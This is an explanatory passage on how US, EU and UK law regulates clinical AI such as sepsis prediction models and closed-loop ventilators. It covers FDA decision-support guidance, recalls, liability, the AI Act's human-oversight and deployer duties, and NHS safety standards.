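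| Options for tomorrow's vancomycin dose | It uses separate test results, and the doctor has time to check the calculation | Probably exempt |
| Vasopressor dose in septic shock | It directs urgent treatment and may analyse a stream of blood pressure readings | Device |
| Closed-loop ventilator | It analyses signals and changes the treatment itself | Device |

The result for the sepsis score follows one of the FDA's examples. By that reasoning, alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model and from the simple rule in the Saudi trial would both be device functions. A company could dispute this in court, because the guidance is only the agency's interpretation.

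The vancomycin program's status is less certain. If it recommended only one dose, the answer would depend on whether other doses were also appropriate. It might also use several drug levels from different days, which might count as a pattern. The FDA treats repeated blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours as a pattern, yet exempts software that reads daily blood chemistry results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids.

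The guidance does not cover AI that renews prescriptions, as Covington notes, so it does not settle whether the software in Utah's trial is a device.

### Whether the change is safe

Supporters say the 2022 guidance regulated useful software that Congress had meant to exempt. Senator Bill Cassidy argued that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, feared developers would limit their products' capabilities to avoid costly regulation. The old rule on lists could also make advice worse. If a patient's allergies ruled out every drug but one, a developer who wanted to stay exempt might have had to list unsuitable drugs as well.

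The objection to the change is that it relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors, and they may not. The legal test is whether the software is meant to let clinicians review its reasons, not whether they do so in practice. In the London simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors let some extreme doses through. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model.

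Gonzalez and Newberger accept that the FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, particularly for risk scores that nobody has properly validated. The FDA also made the changes without asking for public comment first.

The change seems reasonable for advice that a doctor can compare with a guideline, but it is harder to defend for a learned risk score. Even with a list of the model's inputs, a doctor cannot tell whether a patient's 12% risk should be 20%, because that requires outcomes from many similar patients. The FDA could have limited its leniency to scores that had passed a published test at a hospital that did not help build them.

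### Routes to market

A company that makes a regulated device usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. There are three main routes, depending on the device's risk and whether a similar one is already on the market.

| Route | Devices | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the older one, usually shown by technical tests and sometimes by clinical data |
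| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | The benefits outweigh the risks, and specified safeguards can control those risks |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually from clinical studies |

A type of device can move from a harder review route to an easier one. In 2016 the FDA gave premarket approval to the first hybrid closed-loop insulin system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which adjusts background insulin, though the patient must still enter meals. In 2019 it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ controller through De Novo, which created a new device category. Other companies could then seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their controllers with one already in that category. The FDA also used De Novo in 2024 to authorise a machine-learning sepsis test, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore.

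Most AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, often after tests on stored patient data. These tests can show how often a model is right about past cases, but not whether doctors respond well to its advice or whether patients live longer. Even the clinical studies for premarket approval may measure blood glucose instead of survival. A hospital should therefore not treat FDA authorisation as proof that a product improves care.

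### Updating a model without a new review

A company normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can be such a change. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise a company's plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without another application.

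Under FDA guidance from December 2024, reissued in August 2025, a company's plan for updating an AI device should describe the planned changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for a sepsis model might let the company retrain it every year and test each new version on 20,000 hospital stays not used for training. The company could not release a version whose sensitivity fell below 80%. It also could not use the plan to turn a model for adults into one for children, because the device has to keep its intended use.

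Such plans let companies correct drift sooner, but an update that passes the company's tests may still cause trouble at a particular hospital. If the new version gives higher scores on average, the hospital's old threshold will produce more alerts. The hospital needs notice of each update and enough time to retest the threshold.

The FDA has not finished its broader guidance on applications for AI-enabled devices and on managing them after sale. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made this guidance a top priority for the 12 months from October 2026.

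### Recalls and reports of harm

In a 2025 paper, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues studied 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market with little or no clinical testing.

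The figures don't show how often AI itself fails. A recall may involve only a software correction, and the fault may be in the hardware or in ordinary code. Faults are also more likely to be found in a widely sold device. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, which could partly reflect their larger sales. Even so, the number of early recalls suggests that ordinary use soon exposed problems that testing before sale missed.

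The FDA also depends on reports of harm. Hospitals must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer any death that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and nurses can report to the FDA voluntarily. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these reports, because they do not show how often staff used a device or how many incidents went unreported.

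Errors by a learned model are especially easy to miss. If a sepsis model gives a dying patient a low score, staff may see only a death from sepsis and not think to file a report, because no part has broken and no alarm has failed. In another 2025 paper, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined reports on about 950 devices with AI functions and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing their safety. These reporting duties do not apply to exempt decision support, because it is not a device.

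Weak reporting matters for the FDA's ideas about generative AI, which it published in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. It might assess generative AI products somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a first stage that tests clinical knowledge, safety and communication, and a second that gathers evidence from real or realistic use. That evidence could range from a test on old records to a randomised trial.

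The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that prescribes drugs by itself would rank highest for independence. It would be reasonable to accept weaker evidence for such a product only if monitoring were much better than the present reports provide. For instance, a company might have to check a random sample of its prescriptions against patients' later health records. The discussion paper sets no requirements, but the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the coming year.

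### Testing a model on the hospital's own patients

FDA authorisation does not show that a model will work at a particular hospital, as the different results for Epic's sepsis model demonstrate. A hospital can test a model by running it silently for a few months and then comparing its scores with what happened to the patients.

Small hospitals will struggle to measure a model's performance precisely. Suppose 50 patients develop sepsis during the test and the model identifies 40. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If ten of the 50 patients are Black and the model identifies eight of them, the interval for that group is about 49% to 94%. The hospital could not tell whether the model worked as well for Black patients as for others. Several hospitals could pool their results, provided they defined sepsis the same way.

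Many hospitals do not do this testing. In a 2025 paper, *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues studied hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy with data from their own health system, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test locally, so patients at poorer hospitals may have less protection.

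The 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues are higher. Some hospitals may have started testing by then, but their survey also counted less thorough evaluations.

### An owner, an off switch and practice for outages

After installation, each model needs a named owner with the authority to change its threshold or turn it off. A committee can approve the purchase, but a nurse who gets 20 false alerts a night needs someone to call. The owner should track a few figures every month, such as the share of patients with an alert, the share of alerts that reviewers judge correct, and the share that staff dismiss. The hospital should decide in advance which changes in these figures will trigger an investigation.

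The owner also has to be able to switch off the model without shutting down the rest of the health record. Staff need to know at once that it is off, or they may take the absence of alerts to mean that patients are well. While the model is off, the hospital needs a substitute, such as a nurse checking patients for sepsis every four hours with a paper score.

An outage can remove many safeguards at once, including allergy checks, barcode scans and automatic pump programming. In May 2024, a ransomware attack on Ascension, a large US hospital chain, forced staff to work on paper for weeks. A nurse in a neonatal unit told KFF Health News that he had nearly given a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing. Federal security rules require hospitals to have a plan for operating in such an emergency. Hospitals should also practise the plan on real wards, including at night,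 because a nurse who has never calculated an infusion rate by hand needs more than written instructions.

### Guidance from the Joint Commission

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It has seven parts:

- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
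- data security
- continuing checks on quality
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety incidents
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it. It sets no minimum accuracy or limit on false alerts, and such thresholds would be difficult to set for every type of tool. Its most useful part may be the incident reporting, because hospitals could learn from each other's anonymous reports of errors by exempt software as well as by medical devices.

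### The federal rule against discrimination

A federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper scores and fixed rules as well as AI. Since May 2025, these providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

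The Epic Sepsis Model uses age, so hospitals have to include the model. They should check whether it misses more cases in one age group than in another, but they do not have to remove age, which is medically relevant to sepsis.

A model can also discriminate without using any of these inputs. For example, a model that relies on pulse oximeter readings could underestimate the risk to patients with darker skin, because those readings are less accurate for them. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the specific duty to look for risky tools would not cover this model. A hospital that tests only models that use race as an input could therefore miss this bias.

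### The end of the federal disclosure rule

Since the start of 2025, developers of certified electronic health records have had to give hospitals "model cards" for the predictive models they supply, with detailed information such as the training data and tests of accuracy and fairness. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a final rule on 28 October 2026 that ends this duty. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule takes effect on 28 December and also removes the requirement for developers to manage the risks of predictive models.

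When ONC proposed the change, it argued that nobody had shown that model cards were clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. A doctor on a night shift probably would not read a model card, but a hospital committee could use one to see, for example, that a developer had tested a model only at large teaching hospitals.

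The rule also undermines the FDA's approach to exempt software. The FDA expects clinicians to judge the software's advice partly from a description of how the developer built and tested it, but ONC is ending a duty to provide much of that information. Hospitals can still demand it in their contracts. A large health system may succeed, but a small rural hospital has little bargaining power against the company that supplies its entire health record system. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) adds that developers may still have duties under existing contracts, FDA requirements and non-discrimination laws.

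### State laws that require a clinician's review

Some states require a clinician to review what AI produces. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, if they review all records created with it. They must also tell patients they are using AI. In psychotherapy, an Illinois law from August 2025 forbids AI to make therapeutic decisions by itself and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan or recommendation that AI produces.

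Both laws require prior review in at least some cases, but neither limits how many items one clinician may review in an hour. A doctor could comply by glancing at each of a long series of AI-written records for a few seconds before approving it. The Illinois rule does clearly bar AI from treating a patient until the professional has agreed.

### Who may be liable for bad advice

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and caused harm. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by Price, Gerke and Cohen, considers how AI would affect such cases. The table summarises the likely legal position if the patient is harmed.

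| AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Probably not liable | May be liable |
| Unusual care | May be liable | Probably not liable |

The doctor's legally safest course is therefore to provide standard care whatever the AI recommends. This protects patients from some bad advice, but it also discourages doctors from following good advice that differs from current practice. For example, if the AI Clinician correctly recommended an unusually high vasopressor dose, a doctor would take a legal risk by giving it.

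Juries may not follow this pattern exactly. For the 2021 paper *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge written malpractice cases. Participants judged doctors who accepted AI advice to provide standard care more favourably than those who rejected it, but doctors who rejected advice to provide unusual care got no similar benefit. Real jurors would hear experts and debate with each other, so the study is only a rough guide.

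A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for instance if it installs a model without checking it or ignores evidence that the model has become inaccurate. A patient's lawyer might use the hospital's monitoring reports to show that it knew about a fault. This could discourage hospitals from measuring errors, but a hospital that never checked for them would also be difficult to defend.

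Patients may sue the developer too, although courts have not consistently treated software as a product under product liability law. The developer may argue that the doctor was responsible for checking the advice. Federal law also blocks many state-law claims over devices with premarket approval, but it usually blocks fewer over devices with 510(k) clearance. A hospital's contract with the developer may decide who eventually pays, so the hospital should check for clauses that require it to cover the developer's losses.

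In October 2026, healthcare providers' groups urged the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strong for faults in the model itself, which a doctor can't find by reading one recommendation, but weaker when a hospital has chosen a poor threshold or a doctor has ignored an obvious overdose. The FDA can require better evidence and monitoring from developers, but state courts and legislatures largely decide when a doctor or hospital has been negligent.

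## European and British rules

In the European Union, software that a company intends for diagnosing, treating or monitoring patients is usually a medical device, whether it follows fixed rules or has learned from data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice reached this conclusion about a prescribing program that used patients' data to look for drug interactions and excessive doses. The EU has no general exemption like the American one for software whose advice a clinician can check.

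Software that counts as AI may also fall under a second law, the AI Act of 2024, which has its own rules on human oversight. Those rules will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

### How the EU classifies software and closed-loop devices

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). Its Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

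| Worst harm that such a decision could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Other software is in class I.

A doctor who relies on a sepsis model might give antibiotics too late to save the patient, so the model probably belongs in class IIb or III. A company could argue for the lower class because the model only prompts an examination and does not make the diagnosis.

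Closed-loop devices have their own rule, Rule 22. BSI's *MDR Classification Rules*, a summary by a company that certifies devices, lists it as new in this regulation. The rule puts a treatment device in class III if it also has a diagnostic function that significantly determines how it manages the patient. INTELLiVENT-ASV fits this description because it sets the ventilation from its own measurements. An ordinary ventilator, on which staff choose the settings, is usually in class IIb.

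Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)* states that software which drives a device falls within the same class as the device, so a company can't avoid a high risk class by selling the control software separately.

The class determines who checks the product before sale. For most class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that the product complies. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must assess the product. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that a national government has authorised for this work. The assessment is most thorough for class III.

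Some older products have not been through this process yet. Manufacturers may keep selling certain devices under the EU's previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the class, and those rules put much more software in class I. A hospital should therefore ask which rules a product was certified under.

### When a medical device is high-risk AI

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets out two conditions that AI in products such as medical devices must meet to count as high-risk. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an independent assessment. A machine-learning sepsis model in class IIa or above meets both conditions, while AI software in class I usually fails the second.

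The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health. A ventilator's AI would still count even if the manufacturer described it as a way to save nurses' time, because a wrong setting could injure the patient. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count false negatives, delays and drift as possible failures, so a failure does not have to be a crash.

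The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. INTELLiVENT-ASV and the simple sepsis rule in the Saudi trial are therefore probably outside the Act, although INTELLiVENT-ASV is in the highest class of medical device.

The boundary is unclear, however. The Omnibus's list of AI types for notified bodies includes expert systems and systems based on "search and optimisation". INTELLiVENT-ASV calculates the breathing rate that needs the least work, which is a simple form of optimisation. Hamilton Medical would need a legal opinion on whether that is enough to count as AI.

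As a result, a learned model that only warns a nurse has to meet the AI Act's oversight rules, while a ventilator that changes a patient's breathing by fixed rules may not have to. The Medical Device Regulation still requires the ventilator's manufacturer to control its risks, but does not list in detail what the person supervising it must be able to do.

### Article 14 on human oversight

That list is in Article 14 of the AI Act, which is addressed to the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The system must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

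- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state

The company can build these measures into the product, tell the hospital which measures to take, or both. The table shows how they apply to a sepsis model and to the controller of a hypothetical closed-loop ventilator, both trained on data.

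| The person must be able to | Sepsis model | Closed-loop ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Know that the model misses, say, 40% of cases at the chosen threshold | Know which settings the machine controls and which sensor errors it can't detect |
| Notice | See that the share of patients with an alert has doubled | See that oxygen has risen from 35% to 70% although saturation is steady |
| Disregard | Dismiss an alert, or give antibiotics without one | Switch oxygen to manual control and choose another setting |
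| Stop | Turn off the alerts and screen patients on paper | End automatic control while the machine continues to deliver breaths |

With the sepsis model, "a person can intervene" means that a doctor decides how to respond to an alert before any treatment begins. If nobody answers the alert, the model does nothing to the patient. The doctor usually has time to examine the patient and order a test. But the power to intervene helps little when the model misses a case, because there is no alert to override and the doctor has to suspect sepsis without help.

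With the ventilator, a person intervenes after the treatment has changed. The nurse must notice the change, judge that it is wrong and reverse it, perhaps within a few minutes. If she is busy with another patient, she cannot use the manual control until she returns. Turning off the sepsis alerts does no direct harm, but turning off the ventilator could kill the patient, so its safe state has to be a fallback mode that keeps the patient breathing.

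Article 14 requires that people be able to catch errors, but it sets no required success rate. Its provision on automation bias is especially weak because awareness alone is poor protection. The doctors in Pakistan still showed the bias after training. A company could produce better evidence by planting errors in a simulation, as researchers did in London, and reporting how many the staff caught.

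The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from cameras, where at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for a dangerous drug dose.

### Article 26 on the hospital's duties

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. For example, a night nurse who must wait for a manager's permission before taking a ventilator off automatic control lacks the necessary authority. Hospitals may still organise their own staff, and the article does not limit how many patients one nurse may supervise.

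The hospital must also make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. For the sepsis model, it should check that nurses record vital signs on time and that a new laboratory code has not caused blood results to go missing. For the ventilator, the duty covers the patient details that staff enter and their checks on the sensors.

The hospital must monitor the system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think the system may endanger patients even when staff use it correctly, the hospital must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The University of Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in April 2020 shows how hard this rule can be to apply. A flood of alerts might exhaust nurses enough to endanger patients or might only be a nuisance, and the article gives no threshold for deciding which.

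Hospitals that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. The ventilator's log might show that oxygen control stopped at 02:10 and that nobody responded until 02:25. Six months is a short time to keep such evidence, because patients often complain or sue later. If the supplier stores the logs, the hospital should secure access to them in its contract.

After a serious incident, the hospital must tell the provider "immediately". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours. But under the AI Act, the Commission's *Article 73* then requires the provider of a medical device to report only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. If a ventilator injures a patient, the manufacturer reports this under the Medical Device Regulation. If a sepsis model misses more cases in women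 than in men, the AI Act may apply because this could be discrimination. Nurses can't be expected to make that distinction at the bedside, so a hospital needs one internal reporting route for both kinds of incident.

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to tell people, including patients, when high-risk AI helps to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. Most medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead, so this duty often won't apply to them. Annex III does include triage of emergency patients, so a sepsis model that ranks patients in an emergency department might fall under both annexes.

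### Which duties apply now

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of the old deadlines. The new date for medical devices is a year later than the original.

| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Device classes, assessment and incident reports under the Medical Device Regulation | In force, with extra time for some older devices |
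| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | In force |
| Articles 14 and 26 for uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Full compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Hospitals previously had to ensure that staff who use AI were sufficiently AI literate. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

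Many older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a company puts a model on the market before the deadline, the high-risk rules apply only once the company significantly changes the design. Until then, it can keep selling new copies of the same version. This protects hospitals from losing equipment that works, but it also gives companies a reason not to improve an old model. A sepsis model whose performance has drifted for five years might remain exempt, while a better replacement would have to comply.

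Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on national law, so two hospitals with the same software could have different duties.

### The case for and against the delay

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly by pointing to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. This argument is strong for manufacturers, because Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, and without a standard a company can't be sure which tests will satisfy a notified body. It might pay for one set of tests and then have to repeat them.

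The extra time may still be tight. The Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties start, so these bodies will need a new designation to continue.

Clinicians and patients have more to lose. Doctors and nurses remain answerable for decisions they make with AI, and the General Pharmaceutical Council tells pharmacists in Britain the same. But doctors and nurses will wait longer for a legal right to the training and authority they need to oversee it. Meanwhile, patients will depend on each hospital's own monitoring policy.

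The delay is easier to defend for Article 14 than for Article 26, because a hospital doesn't need a European standard to name a supervisor, keep logs or check how many patients have an alert. The harm from waiting is probably greater for sepsis models than for closed-loop ventilators, which already receive the strictest assessment under device law. A hospital can adopt the Article 26 duties now, and it would be sensible to write them into any contract that runs past 2028.

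### The proposed reform of device law

A further change could exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed a reform that would simplify the Medical Device Regulation and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A. Only a small part of the Act applies to those in Section B, so the law for each type of product has to supply the detailed requirements.

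The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply to those devices from August 2028 unless the Parliament and Council agree to the reform or another amendment first.

The Commission has to write requirements equivalent to Article 14, on human oversight, into machinery law, along with some of the manufacturer's other duties. It does not have to carry over Article 26, which covers the duties of organisations that use AI. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, companies would still have to design for human oversight, but hospitals might have no duty under EU law to train supervisors or suspend a dangerous model. Device law is mainly about manufacturers, so lawmakers would have to add the hospital's duties to it.

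The reform could also change how the AI Act applies to medical software by changing device classes. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) list the annex with the classification rules among those to be changed. If some software moved down to class I, it would no longer need a notified body and would usually stop being high-risk AI, even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

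A smaller change, already law, requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law gives protection equal to or better than the AI Act's. The Commission can then limit the overlapping duties, including those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26.

### Britain's device rules

Neither the Medical Device Regulation nor the AI Act applies in Great Britain, although Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The MHRA enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. Britain has no separate law for medical AI, so the ordinary device rules apply to any AI that a company intends for a medical purpose.

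The British classes have the same names as the EU's, but the British rules are older and more lenient with software. Much software is in class I, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. The British rules also have no equivalent of the EU's Rule 22, so a closed-loop ventilator can be one class lower than in the EU. The MHRA has planned since 2022 to put more software in higher classes. For now, it accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark, and a hospital can prefer a product that a notified body has assessed under the newer EU rules.

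Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to collect safety data more actively after sale. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. These reports have the same weakness as the American ones, because they depend on someone suspecting the software.

### The National Health Service's safety standards

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two further standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They cover software that follows fixed rules as well as AI, and they can apply to software that is not a medical device. Both the manufacturer and the hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered health professional trained in managing risk. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, which explains why the remaining risks are acceptable.

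For a sepsis model, one hazard might be that a nurse sees no alert and delays calling a doctor. The hospital would rate how likely and how serious this is, then choose a control, such as regular screening on paper. Before the model went live, the clinical safety officer would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. If the supplier released a new version, the hospital would have to review the hazard again.

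DCB0160 therefore already requires some of what Article 26 will require in the EU. It is stricter in one respect, because the hospital must assess the software's risks on its own wards before using it. But it sets no minimum sensitivity, and the quality of a safety case depends heavily on the officer's time and independence. The standards suit a sepsis model better than a ventilator, whose built-in controller falls mainly under device law.

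### The national commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up a commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* describes it as an expert body without statutory powers. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that the present rules were sufficient. People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the percentage does not measure opinion among clinicians or the public as a whole.

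The MHRA published the commission's final recommendations on 10 September 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists, whose members already work with many AI products, welcomed them. According to its *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, they include faster access to safe and effective AI, continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said patients want to know when AI is used, want it to support clinicians rather than replace them, and want clear accountability if something goes wrong.

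These are recommendations only. The government has said it will respond separately, and changes to the device regulations would need legislation.

Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* describes a proposal to authorise AI in stages, similar to Utah's phases for prescription renewals. It is named after the plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new sepsis model, for example, might start at a few hospitals under close monitoring and spread only after good results. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner and reveal problems that tests on old records miss.

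The benefit of a staged scheme depends on what a product must show before it moves to the next stage. Utah's signed agreement with Doctronic did not specify this. A British scheme should set its pass mark in advance, require enough cases to detect the harms that matter, and have someone other than the manufacturer count those harms.
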